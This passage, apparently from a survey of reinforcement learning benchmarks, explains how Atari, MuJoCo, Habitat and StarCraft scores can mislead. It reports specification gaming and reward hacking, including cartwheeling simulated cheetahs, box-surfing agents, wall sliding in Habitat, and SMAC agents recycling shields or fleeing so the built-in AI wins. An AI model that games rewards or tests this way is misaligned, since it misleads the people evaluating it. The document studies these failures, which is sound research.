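The average delay is ς/(1 − ς), or a third of a frame, and a frame lasts a sixtieth of a second. An agent that watches the screen can usually correct for the delay, but one replaying a memorised sequence can't. How much the delay harms the replay depends on how precise the timing must be. If each of the 20 changes can come one frame late without harm, the chance of success rises from 0.3% to about 28%.

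### Other ways of adding randomness

Researchers had already tried several other ways to discourage memorisation. A common one is to begin each test episode with a random number of "no-ops", steps on which the agent does nothing. This defeats a program that knows only one sequence of actions. But the game is still deterministic afterwards, so with up to 30 no-ops there are at most 31 openings, and a program can learn a sequence for each. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well with no-ops, and that no-ops make no difference in Freeway. Starting from positions taken from human play has the same weakness. It also makes scores hard to compare, because an agent that starts partway through a game of Pong, for example, can no longer score the full 21 points.

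Random no-ops at the start also do little to prevent agents from exploiting bugs that need precise timing. Machado and colleagues give Q*bert as an example, and the evolved agent described earlier triggered its million-point bug in eight of 30 runs despite the no-ops.

Random frame skips come closest to sticky actions. OpenAI's Gym library used them to make each action last a random number of frames, which disrupts the timing of a memorised sequence throughout the episode. However, each new action still takes effect immediately, and the agent can't respond to events until the current action ends. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would also disrupt memorised sequences, but it can ruin good play. In Q*bert, a single wrong hop can send the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, an agent approaching the edge can release the joystick a little early, and the old move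 is unlikely to continue long enough to carry it over.

### Walking without feedback

Sticky actions deal with memorised button presses, but a robot that walks in a regular rhythm may not need to memorise much. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved each joint of five simulated MuJoCo bodies according to a formula:

desired joint angle = a · sin(θ + φ) + b

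Here a is the size of the swing, b its midpoint and φ its timing relative to the other joints. The angle θ increases with time, at one constant speed while the sine is positive and another while it is negative, and all the joints share these two speeds. A search program adjusted about a dozen such numbers to increase the total reward per episode, and the movements did not depend on anything the body sensed.

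The table compares this policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), both of which train neural networks. Each was trained for a million steps, except in the last column, where the open-loop policy was trained for three million. Scores are averages over ten runs.

| Task | SAC | PPO | Open-loop | Open-loop, triple training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
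| Half Cheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,817 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

The open-loop policy beat PPO in three tasks and SAC in one. (The PPO results for Hopper and Walker are identical, including the margin of error, so one of them is probably a misprint.) Swimmer, a snake-like body with two driven joints, needs little more than the right rhythm. The open-loop policy scored 356 there, but −82 when Raffin and colleagues removed the timing difference between the joints. They had expected it to do well in Swimmer, but were surprised that it could keep Hopper and Walker upright.

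The agent can't respond when something goes wrong. Random pushes lowered its score, and it can't get up after a fall. It also still uses some feedback, because a standard controller reads each joint's actual position and speed to convert the desired angles into forces. Raffin and colleagues count that controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with one.

Ignoring the sensors also had advantages. When the researchers added noise to one sensor or made it fail, SAC's score fell quickly, while the open-loop score did not change. They then tried both methods on a real, cat-sized four-legged robot, without any special preparation for the move from simulation. SAC was faster in simulation, at 0.81 metres per second against 0.55. On the real robot, it reached only 0.04 because its commands were too jerky, while the open-loop policy reached 0.36. If the aim is to get a real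 robot to walk, the simulated scores ranked these two policies in the wrong order.

### Linear policies

A linear policy uses its observations in the simplest way, multiplying each measurement, such as a joint's angle or speed, by a fixed weight and adding up the results to get the force for each motor. In 2017 many researchers assumed that movements like running required neural networks with several layers. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear policies on six MuJoCo tasks and compared them with published results for such networks. With exploration noise turned off, the linear policies came within 14% of the networks' scores on five tasks and scored far higher on Swimmer, at 366 against 131. On Humanoid, the most complex body, they scored 6,440 against 6,482.

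These policies worked only in conditions close to those they trained in. Every episode began with the body upright in nearly the same position, so the walker learned a stable gait but fell after a small push and could not get up. The swimmer could not turn when the researchers changed its heading. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore designed harder versions of the tasks, in which the walker sometimes started on the ground. In these versions, a linear policy learned to get up and move forward, though its gait was less efficient than a neural network's. The best results came from a linear policy whose input was 500 fixed, random combinations of the measurements. How well a policy withstood pushes depended heavily on the variety of starting positions, and adding layers brought no clear advantage.

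Even the training method can be simple. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies, starting with every weight at zero. Their program changed the weights by a small random amount, ran one episode with that change and one with its opposite, and moved the weights towards whichever scored higher. It averaged these steps over many random changes. The policies scored over 11,500 on Humanoid, the highest result reported at the time. On Half Cheetah they reached 5,024, less than half of SAC's roughly 11,500 after the same amount of training.

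Mania and colleagues also pointed out that Humanoid scores are easy to misread. The environment gives 5 points for every step on which the humanoid has not fallen, so standing still for a full episode of 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000. Other researchers had used scores of 2,500 and 5,280 as thresholds for success. A humanoid can pass the lower threshold without taking a step, and needs only a little forward movement to pass the higher one. Random search got stuck on standing still, so Mania and colleagues left the bonus out during training and restored it for the published scores.

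When repeated with 100 random seeds, the training succeeded about 70% of the time on every task except Walker2d, where it succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirling motion. The reward does not distinguish these gaits from ordinary walking, so their scores mislead only readers who assume the humanoid walks naturally.

*Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* extended the comparison to Atari. Its linear policies read the 128 bytes of the console's memory, which directly record things like positions and scores, instead of the screen. The Space Invaders policy had 768 weights, compared with about 1.5 million in DQN's network. The table gives the average best score per training run for the strongest of three search methods, the score of the best policy from any run, and DQN's published score.

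| Game | Linear, average | Linear, best policy | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 88,580 | 103,500 | 85,641 |
| Boxing | 96.8 | 100 | 71.8 |
| Pong | 7.4 | 21 | 18.9 |
| Q*bert | 7,385 | 14,700 | 10,596 |
| Space Invaders | 1,972 | 2,635 | 1,976 |
| Beam Rider | 2,222 | 5,072 | 6,846 |
| Crazy Climber | 36,170 | 57,600 | 114,103 |
| Enduro | 69.0 | 102 | 301.8 |
| Seaquest | 959 | 1,470 | 5,286 |

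The best linear policies beat DQN in five of the nine games, but those scores are the luckiest results. On average, the linear policies beat DQN only in Atlantis and Boxing. DQN also had the harder task of working out the state of the game from the picture. The experiment did not use sticky actions, so it doesn't show how much the linear policies depended on events happening at exactly the same moment each time.

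### Guessing the weights at random

The simplest baseline is an agent that never learns. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) generated 10,000 small neural networks of each size with random weights and ran each one for 20 episodes on five classic control tasks from OpenAI's Gym. The table gives the best average score in each group, next to the score that counts as solving the task.

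| Task | Solved at | Best linear network | Best network with two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 | 200 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 0 | 96.1 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 | −123.3 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 | −76.0 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −811.6 | −635.3 |

In CartPole, the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. More than 3% of the random linear networks solved it. At a rate of 3%, finding a solution takes about 33 guesses on average. Oller and colleagues conclude that CartPole is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated algorithms. Guessing did not come close to solving Pendulum, so even these small textbook tasks differ greatly in difficulty. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) later extended the analysis of random policies to MuJoCo and the DeepMind Control Suite.

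### What a trivial baseline proves

A trivial baseline is a policy too simple to have the intended skill, run to see how much score it can get. If it reaches a certain score, then that score alone can't show that another agent has the skill. But it doesn't show that the other agent lacks the skill either. Bayes' rule makes the difference clear:

odds of skill after seeing the score = odds before × P(score | skill) / P(score | no skill)

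If a baseline that ignores its observations scores well, a policy can get that score without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. How well the score still measures that skill depends on how often the training method being evaluated produces such policies, and a baseline found by a different method is little evidence of how often that happens.

The Brute scored 6,909 points in deterministic Asterix without reacting to the screen, beating DQN's 3,501, so DQN might also have been memorising. But DQN scored nearly as well when it trained with sticky actions, where memorised sequences fail, so the method can learn to react. This is weaker evidence about any particular network trained on the deterministic game, because Machado and colleagues trained new networks for the sticky version. Testing whether an existing network relies on exact timing would require running that same network with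 sticky actions.

The meaning of a baseline's high score also depends on which skill the baseline lacks. The random networks that solve CartPole use their observations to balance the pole, so their scores describe their behaviour correctly, even though their success means that the task is too easy to rank good algorithms. The open-loop cheetah does run, and its score is misleading only as evidence of something more, such as the ability to recover from a push. An open-loop baseline is therefore most informative when a benchmark is supposed to require reactions to events, as researchers later showed with a StarCraft benchmark.

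A baseline's score is only a lower limit on what a policy without the skill can achieve, and a longer search may raise it. Tripling the training raised the open-loop policy's score on Half Cheetah from 2,400 to 4,003. PPO scored 1,770 on the same task, less than the open-loop policy, so its score is no evidence that feedback helped it run. SAC scored 10,538, well above the open-loop policy's best score.

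## How do agents profit from errors in physics simulators?

A physics simulator only approximates real motion, so an agent trained in one can earn reward with movements that no real body could make. The error may be in the simulated contact forces, how the designers let the agent move, or the reward code. Some strange gaits arise without any error, because the reward doesn't rule them out.

### How a simulator computes motion

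MuJoCo divides time into short steps. At each step it adds up the forces on every joint, converts them to accelerations and moves the body. The documentation, MuJoCo's *Computation*, gives the equation of motion as

M·v̇ + c = τ + Jᵀf

Here M is the body's inertia, v̇ the acceleration of its joints, and c the combined effect of gravity and the body's own motion. The motors and other applied forces make up τ, and f stands for the contact forces, which Jᵀ converts into forces on the joints. In the simplest scheme, the program then updates the body over a step of length h:

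new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration

new position = old position + h × new velocity

A physics simulator that advances in time steps can treat acceleration as constant during each step, although real forces change continuously. Suppose friction slows a wheel at a rate of 250 times its speed per second. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the new speed is (1 − 2.5) times the old one, or −1.5 times. The wheel reverses at every step and spins faster each time, so it gains energy from a force that should only remove it. With a step of 0.001 seconds, the factor is 0.75 and the wheel slows down. The MuJoCo simulator has methods that prevent some of these instabilities.

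Contact is harder to simulate, because the force on a foot changes abruptly when it hits the floor. MuJoCo lets bodies overlap slightly and finds the contact forces by solving an optimisation problem. MuJoCo's developers acknowledge that friction may remove less energy than it should as a result, and that an object can't start to slip without moving slightly away from the surface. They call these effects "numerically small yet undesirable", but argue that soft contact is often more realistic than hard contact because real materials deform.

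That defence is reasonable at ordinary speeds but weaker at high ones. *Half Cheetah* uses time steps of 0.01 seconds, so a foot moving at 10 metres per second travels 10 centimetres between calculations and may be well inside the floor before the program registers contact. Training also tries millions of movements and reinforces those that earn more reward, so an error that is negligible in one time step can become part of a gait.

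### What the reward terms allow

The goal of the Humanoid task, according to Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page, is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. By default, the reward at each step is

5 if upright + 1.25 × forward speed − 0.1 × sum of squared actions − contact penalty

The humanoid counts as upright as long as the centre of its torso is between 1 and 2 metres above the ground. The episode ends when the torso leaves that range, or after 1,000 steps, which is 15 seconds of simulated time. The humanoid has 17 actions, each between −0.4 and 0.4, so the penalty for effort is at most 0.27 points per step. A combined contact force of 1,000 newtons reduces the reward by half a point.

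At low speeds, most of the reward therefore comes from the bonus for staying upright. A humanoid has to move at 4 metres per second to earn as much from its speed as from the bonus. If it runs at that speed but falls after 400 steps, it scores about 4,000, while standing still scores about 5,000. This is why the random search described earlier got stuck.

Half Cheetah has no bonus for staying upright and no height limit. The table shows what each term was for and what else it allows.

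| Term or rule | Intended effect | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed, both tasks | Running | Cartwheeling, sliding or hopping |
| Effort penalty, both tasks | Economical movement | Jerky movement, since the penalty is small |
| Upright bonus, Humanoid | Keeping its balance | Standing still |
| Height limit, Humanoid | Ending the episode after a fall | Any gait that keeps the torso high enough |

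Researchers have had to add missing reward terms themselves. In *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020), the simulated cheetah tended to turn upside down as it gained speed. The researchers gave its tilt more weight in the reward and stopped the run if it tipped more than 90 degrees in either direction.

### The cartwheeling cheetah

The most extreme Half Cheetah scores came from an experiment on tuning. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to know whether software could choose a learning method's settings better than human experts. The method they tuned, PETS, is model-based, which means that it learns to predict the environment and plans with those predictions:

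1. It trains several neural networks to predict how the body will move after each action.
2. Before acting, it proposes many short sequences of actions, predicts the reward of each and refines the most promising ones.
3. It acts, observes the result and plans again. After each trial of 1,000 steps, it retrains the networks on the enlarged data.

Zhang and colleagues tested several tuning methods over 300 trials. The most successful on Half Cheetah was population-based training, which runs many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best.

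Agents that ran normally scored around 10,000, or about 10 metres per second. But some tuned agents learned to cartwheel repeatedly, which was much faster. When population-based training tuned the settings of the prediction networks, the top five agents averaged about 50,000, or roughly 50 metres per second (180 kilometres an hour). At that speed, the body moves half a metre in each simulation step. Some agents went so fast that the numbers overflowed and the simulation failed. The researchers stopped plotting a tuning method's results once a third of its agents had failed this way.

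The cartwheel exploits a gap in the reward, which is given for speed in any posture, while the overflow is a simulator error. It isn't clear at what score between 10,000 and 50,000 points the motion stops being physically possible, but rerunning the same agents with a shorter time step would help determine this.

The cartwheel also changed which tuning method looked best. One variant of population-based training sent agents back to an earlier state when their performance dropped sharply. When this variant tuned the planner's settings, all its agents learned to run fast, but none learned to roll, because an agent has to stumble before it can discover the cartwheel. Most of them scored around 10,000 by the end. Ordinary population-based training scored higher because a few of its agents learned to roll. A reader who saw only the scores would think that sending agents back had made them worse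 at running.

The paper presents the broken simulator as a sign of how well tuning works, and describes the results as a new state of the art. Several of the same researchers were more critical of the benchmark in an article for a wider audience, *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that the field had come to treat MuJoCo scores as a substitute for real-world performance, which left its progress open to gaming, and they called for new simulators and tasks.

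Researchers still use Half Cheetah to compare tuning methods. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an automated system that raised a score from 3,512 to 7,622, and *ALMAB-DC* (2026) ranks search methods by average scores between 6,370 and 9,602. These scores are all within the range of ordinary running, although readers can't tell from a score whether the cheetah was upright.

### The humanoid that glides on its hips

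Humanoid ends an episode when the agent falls below a height limit. This saves computing time and makes learning easier, because the agent doesn't spend the rest of the episode thrashing on the ground. Batra and colleagues removed the limit to see what would happen, and described the result to Dharna and colleagues. Batra's team used an algorithm that searches for many different gaits instead of one high-scoring gait, and sorts them by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. They had assumed that no gait could have a value of zero for both feet. The humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

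Dharna and colleagues group this case with others in which agents exploit weaknesses in an environment, but they give no score for it, and sliding on one's hips may be physically possible. The algorithm was also looking for unusual amounts of foot contact, so the case doesn't show that ordinary training would find the same gait. The current reward, in version 5 of the task, would discourage the gait because a humanoid with its torso below one metre gets no upright bonus, even with the height limit switched off. It would have to move 4 metres per second faster than an upright humanoid to make up the difference.

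### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40% of it. On each step after that, every hider gained 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score.

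The teams repeatedly adapted to each other. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls, and by about 110 million, the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the final stage. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building anything.

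An agent can surf on a box because it can push itself in any direction, whether or not it is touching the ground. If it holds on to the box while standing on top, the box moves with it. A real person can't move a box this way, because the pull of their hands and the push of their feet cancel out. The simulator correctly calculated the box's motion from the forces it was given, but the designers' movement rule was unrealistic because it applied a force to the agent without anything for the agent to push against.

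In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders exploited an error in how the simulator handled contact between objects. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the play area at an angle that sent it through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use it. Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings adds that seekers could run up a ramp against a wall at an angle that launched them into the air.

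In early versions, the play area had no boundary, and some hiders picked up an object and ran away behind it forever. Packt Hub says this was rare, while Dharna and colleagues say it meant the hiders always won. The designers fixed it by adding walls and a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

None of these tricks inflated a benchmark score. One team's gain is the other's loss, so the reward doesn't measure how skilled the agents are. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* says that tracking reward is not enough to evaluate progress. The tricks do weaken the claim that competition produces skills relevant to humans. Baker and colleagues list both building a shelter and surfing on a box among the six stages of strategy that emerged, but building a shelter is a better example of such a skill.

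### Errors in the task code

Bugs in the software around a simulator can also change a score, even if the agent behaves identically. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* gives the history of the standard tasks, from version 0 in 2016 to version 5, the latest, which came with release 1.0 of the Gymnasium library. The robot models date from about 2012, and Farama Foundation calls them unrealistic compared with actual robots. The table lists the main errors and changes.

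| Version | Error or change | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3, with MuJoCo 2.0 | Contact forces were always zero in Ant and Humanoid | Agents lacked information, and hard contacts cost nothing |
| 2 and 3, from Gym 0.21 | Humanoid's robot model changed slightly | Results before and after the change are not comparable |
| 4 | The contact penalty was always zero in Humanoid | Hard contacts cost nothing |
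| Before 5 | Walker2d's right foot had a friction of 0.9 and its left foot 1.9 | The two legs behaved differently |
| Before 5 | Robots got the upright bonus even after falling | Learning was slower |

The contact-force error was easy to miss because the tasks still ran. In 2019 a user called pratikac noticed that 84 of the 111 numbers the Ant agent received were always zero (*Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*). Another user traced the problem to MuJoCo 2.0, which no longer ran the relevant calculation by default. According to a reply reproduced by Lightrun, the maintainers made contact forces optional in version 4 of the tasks instead of restoring them, because agents had learned successfully without them. Version 5 restored the contact-force penalty in Humanoid.

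The two errors probably had a small effect on Humanoid's reward. If the combined contact force averages 400 newtons, the missing penalty would have subtracted 0.08 points per step, or 80 points over a full episode. The bonus after a fall adds at most 5 points per episode under the default settings, because the episode ends as soon as the humanoid falls. But both errors affect what the agent learns, so the difference in final scores could be larger.

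Users of the Ant task disagreed about what the errors meant for published research. One asked whether papers that used MuJoCo 2.0 were still trustworthy. Another replied that comparing their scores with those from earlier versions was pointless, but that comparisons between methods in the same version were as valid as ever. The first user then suggested that one algorithm might beat another in MuJoCo 2.0 but lose to it in 1.5. Neither gave an example, but *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that using MuJoCo 1.50.1 was significant for replicating various papers.

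Farama Foundation now recommends version 5 but maintains version 4 so that researchers can reproduce earlier results. Version 4 therefore remains in use, for example in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), which uses its Half Cheetah environment. These errors don't affect Half Cheetah, because it has neither a contact penalty nor an upright bonus. Humanoid scores, however, are hard to compare unless the version is reported.

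### Simulators on graphics processors

Many researchers now simulate robots on graphics processors, which can run thousands of copies of a task at once. MuJoCo Warp, the version of MuJoCo for these processors, was officially released with MuJoCo 3.5.0 in February 2026. Faster simulation gives agents more experience and therefore more chances to find an error in the simulator.

The newer simulators also make approximations. According to Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution*, the Genesis simulator uses a pyramid instead of the cone that normally describes the limits of friction. This is faster to compute, but makes friction slightly stronger in some directions than in others. Newton, also a newer simulator, can use MuJoCo to do its calculations, but *MuJoCo Integration* says that many of Newton's properties carry over differently or not at all. An agent might therefore learn a gait in one simulator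 that fails in another.

Developers also prepare for simulations that break down, as the cheetah's did. The training framework documented by mujocolab has a "NaN guard", named after the "not a number" value that a failed calculation produces. It saves the simulation's state so that the developer can reconstruct the failure. Such a guard would catch an overflow, but not a cartwheel at a speed the simulator can still handle.

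A reward can rule out the cartwheel directly. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) runs Half Cheetah in MuJoCo Warp and adds two penalties to the usual reward, one for a low torso and one equal to three times the square of the torso's tilt in radians. The penalty for tilting by 57 degrees cancels the reward for moving at 3 metres per second, and the penalty for being upside down is about 30 points per step. The paper's simulation steps are 0.025 seconds long, two and a half times the standard length. Its scores are therefore not comparable with ordinary Half Cheetah scores, even though the robot is the same.

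### Sliding along walls in Habitat

The clearest evidence that a simulator error can mislead researchers comes from a navigation task. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent that outperforms another in simulation also does so on a real robot. They used Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces that had been used for a public competition in 2019. The agent is given the distance and direction to a point and has to reach it using a camera and an accurate position sensor.

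When an agent in the Habitat simulator walks into a wall, it slides along the wall instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes them easier for people to control. Trained agents used the sliding to cut corners, which the real robot couldn't do because its bump sensors stopped it on contact. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line between its start and end points, even if that line went through a wall, so the route looked shorter than it was.

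Kadian and colleagues scanned a real room of 6.5 by 10 metres to make a virtual copy, then tested nine agents with different sensors and training conditions in both. In each room, every agent made five journeys, three times each, in each of three arrangements of obstacles, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while one simulated test of all nine agents took less than a minute.

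The table shows SPL, or success weighted by path length. A failed journey scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. "Estimated depth" means the agent had an ordinary camera and software that estimated distances from its images. Noise is the amount of random error in the agent's movements during training.

| Sensor | Noise in training | Sliding in training | Real robot | Simulation, sliding on | Simulation, sliding off |
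|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.5 | off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Depth | 1.0 | off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | 0.5 | off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | 1.0 | off | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Colour | 0.5 | off | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | 1.0 | off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Depth | 0 | on | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated depth | 0 | on | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0 | on | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

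With sliding on, the last two agents scored 0.80 and the best agent scored 0.81. On the real robot, they scored 0.58 and 0.61, while the best agent scored 0.74. Turning sliding off in the test revealed most of this difference without any retraining. The best agent's lead over the next best grew from 0.01 to 0.06.

To measure how well simulation predicted reality, Kadian and colleagues used a correlation coefficient, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. They also counted how many of the 36 pairs of agents ranked in a different order on the real robot than in simulation.

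| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, by SPL | 9 | 5 |

They found the better setting by trying sliding on and off at eleven levels of movement noise. Trying that many settings could have produced a good match by chance, but the best setting and the competition's both had no noise, so the two columns differ only in sliding.

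The result is still uncertain because it rests on nine agents in one room. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.55 to 0.75, and the interval for 0.844 from about 0.41 to 0.97. The first correlation may be low partly because the test was too easy. With sliding on, all but one agent succeeded on nearly every journey, so their success rates varied too little to predict much. This problem affects the SPL scores less, and their correlation improved less.

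Agents that had not trained with sliding also benefited from it. When Kadian and colleagues ran all nine agents in a larger collection of scanned buildings, turning sliding off lowered SPL by an average of 0.27 for agents trained with sliding and 0.17 for the others. Some of the inflation therefore arose without a learned exploit, because the simulator let agents keep moving after collisions that would have stopped a real robot.

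Most researchers in this area now turn sliding off, but it is still on by default. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) checked the public code for several navigation methods and found one, FGPrompt, that left sliding on. Running the code confirmed that sliding was on during both training and testing.

Simulated scores can mislead even when the agent doesn't exploit an error in the simulator. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared simulated and real results on four tasks for robot arms and hands. The correlation was −0.475 when the simulated scores came from a standard benchmark, so methods that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. It rose to 0.895 when the researchers matched the simulation more closely to the real set-up.

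### When an unrealistic gait matters

Many papers use Half Cheetah only to compare learning algorithms. For that purpose, a cartwheel is as good a solution as a run, just as the CoastRunners loop would have been a success if the only goal were to maximise points.

This defence holds for a claim about maximising that particular reward, but most papers are meant to show that an algorithm will also do well on other tasks. One rare gait can then distort the comparison. Suppose algorithm A produces four cheetahs that score 10,000 by running and one that scores 50,000 by cartwheeling, while all five of algorithm B's cheetahs run and score 12,000. A has the higher average, at 18,000 against 12,000, even though four of its five cheetahs scored lower than all of B's. B has the higher median. The average doesn't show whether A's cartwheel is a lucky accident or a sign of better exploration.

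A score that depends on simulator errors can't support a claim about robots, because a real robot can't slide along walls or pull itself through the air. Even if every gait looks plausible, the simulator may rank policies incorrectly. One four-legged robot walked faster with an open-loop policy than with a trained network, the reverse of the simulated ranking.

The risk also grows as algorithms improve. The Farama Foundation says that current methods can solve the most complex of the standard MuJoCo tasks, and Lambert and colleagues judged in 2021 that the best algorithms were already close to the limit of realistic behaviour. Once an agent runs about as fast as its simulated body can, a much higher score probably means that it has found another way to move.

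## Do StarCraft, NetHack and offline benchmarks have the same problem?

StarCraft, NetHack and offline benchmarks have different faults, but in each an agent can score well without the ability its score is supposed to measure. In a popular set of StarCraft battles, teams of agents could win while seeing almost nothing of the fight. In NetHack, programs collected many points near the entrance of a dungeon they were meant to explore. In offline benchmarks, where agents learn from recordings, simulated robots learned to hop and walk even after researchers had replaced every reward with zero.

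### A reward for damage

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build armies and fight with them. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned its battles into a test of cooperation, usually called SMAC. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, such as a soldier, and sees only what is within a fixed distance of that unit. The game's built-in AI, a hand-written program, controls the enemy. The 14 scenarios range from battles between identical armies to one in which six units must block a narrow passage against 24. To win, the agents need tactics like concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time, or retreating while they shoot so that short-range enemies never reach them.

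The published score is the win rate, the percentage of test battles in which the team kills every enemy before time runs out. During training, however, the agents normally receive a more detailed reward, because a signal that comes only at the end of a battle says little about which actions helped. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, give its default values:

reward per step = health and shield points removed from enemies + 10 per enemy killed + 200 for winning

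SMAC then rescales the reward so that removing every enemy's health and shields once, and winning, should give a total of 20.

Units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that grow back if nobody hits them for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the trained agents exploited this by repeatedly letting a Protoss unit's shields recover and shooting them down again when they could have killed the unit.

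This was worthwhile under the formula. If an enemy army has five units with 800 health and shield points in total, a clean victory earns 800 + 50 + 200 = 1,050 points, which SMAC rescales to 20. Shooting off 200 points of regrown shield therefore earns as much as the bonus for winning, and a team that does this before it wins gets both.

The exploit inflated the training reward but not the published score. A team that keeps damaging regrown shields until time runs out loses the battle, and one that eventually wins is credited with only one win. SMAC reports the win rate separately from the reward, so readers would still have recognized poor play. Dharna and colleagues write that the designers patched the exploit, but do not explain how. Some reward for regrown shields evidently remained, because Michalski and colleagues note in their 2023 description of SMAC that regeneration can still raise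 a team's total reward above 20.

### Letting the game fight

Another exploit did affect the win rate. In early experiments, the researchers trained agents without the reward for damage. SMAC's simple alternative rewards winning directly, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Jakob Foerster, one of SMAC's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards rose and the team thought training was going as planned. When the team looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the learning program controlled them. Once outside, their units reverted to StarCraft's built-in AI, which was good enough to win the battle.

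Samvelyan and colleagues fixed this by changing how the software handled the boundary, so that the built-in AI no longer took over. They also turned off a milder form of help for the agents' units. In the ordinary game, an idle unit automatically fires back when attacked, but the agents' units fight only if their agents order them to.

Neither account gives the number of training runs or the size of the effect, so we can't tell from them how often agents learn such tricks. They do show the limits of two common remedies. Measuring the win rate separately from the reward exposes shield recycling, but it doesn't expose agents that leave the field, because those battles count as wins. Rewarding only victory removes the incentive to recycle shields, but the agents learned to leave the field under just such a reward.

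### Winning with little more than a clock

By 2022 the best algorithms won nearly every battle in most SMAC scenarios. Ellis, Moalla and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, suspected that the battles were too predictable. Each scenario always had the same units in the same starting positions, so a team might be able to repeat one sequence of actions without reacting to the enemy. To test this, the researchers used two standard algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, to train open-loop policies, in which each agent received only the current time step and its own identity. The comparison agents also received their usual observations.

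Ellis and colleagues published the win rates as curves, averaged over three training runs, and described the results by scenario:

| Scenario | Agents' army against enemy army | Open-loop result |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z | Identical mixed Protoss armies of 5, 8 and 9 units | MAPPO wins as often as with full observations |
| bane_vs_bane | Identical armies of 24 | MAPPO wins as often as with full observations |
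| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | Marines against a larger group of marines | High win rates, but well below those with full observations |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 large walkers against 64 small, fast units | MAPPO learns nothing, QMIX does well |
| MMM2 | 10 mixed units against 12 | QMIX does well |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 marines against 6 | No good policy |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 Protoss units against 9 | No good policy |
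| 6h_vs_8z | 6 ranged units against 8 close-combat units | No good policy |
| corridor | 6 units against 24 | No good policy |

These were the only four scenarios in which neither algorithm found a good open-loop policy. How hard a scenario was for ordinary agents did not reliably predict whether an open-loop policy would do well in it. In 2019 Samvelyan and colleagues rated bane_vs_bane as hard because most of their algorithms struggled with it, yet a team could win it without seeing the enemy.

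The agents still had some information about the battle, because Ellis and colleagues left in place SMAC's list of currently available actions, which includes attacking a particular enemy only when that enemy is in range. A policy that strongly favours attacking will therefore advance until a target comes into range and then shoot, which is a crude reaction to events. The experiment may overstate how well pure memorisation works, but it does show that the winning agents needed very little of the information SMAC provides.

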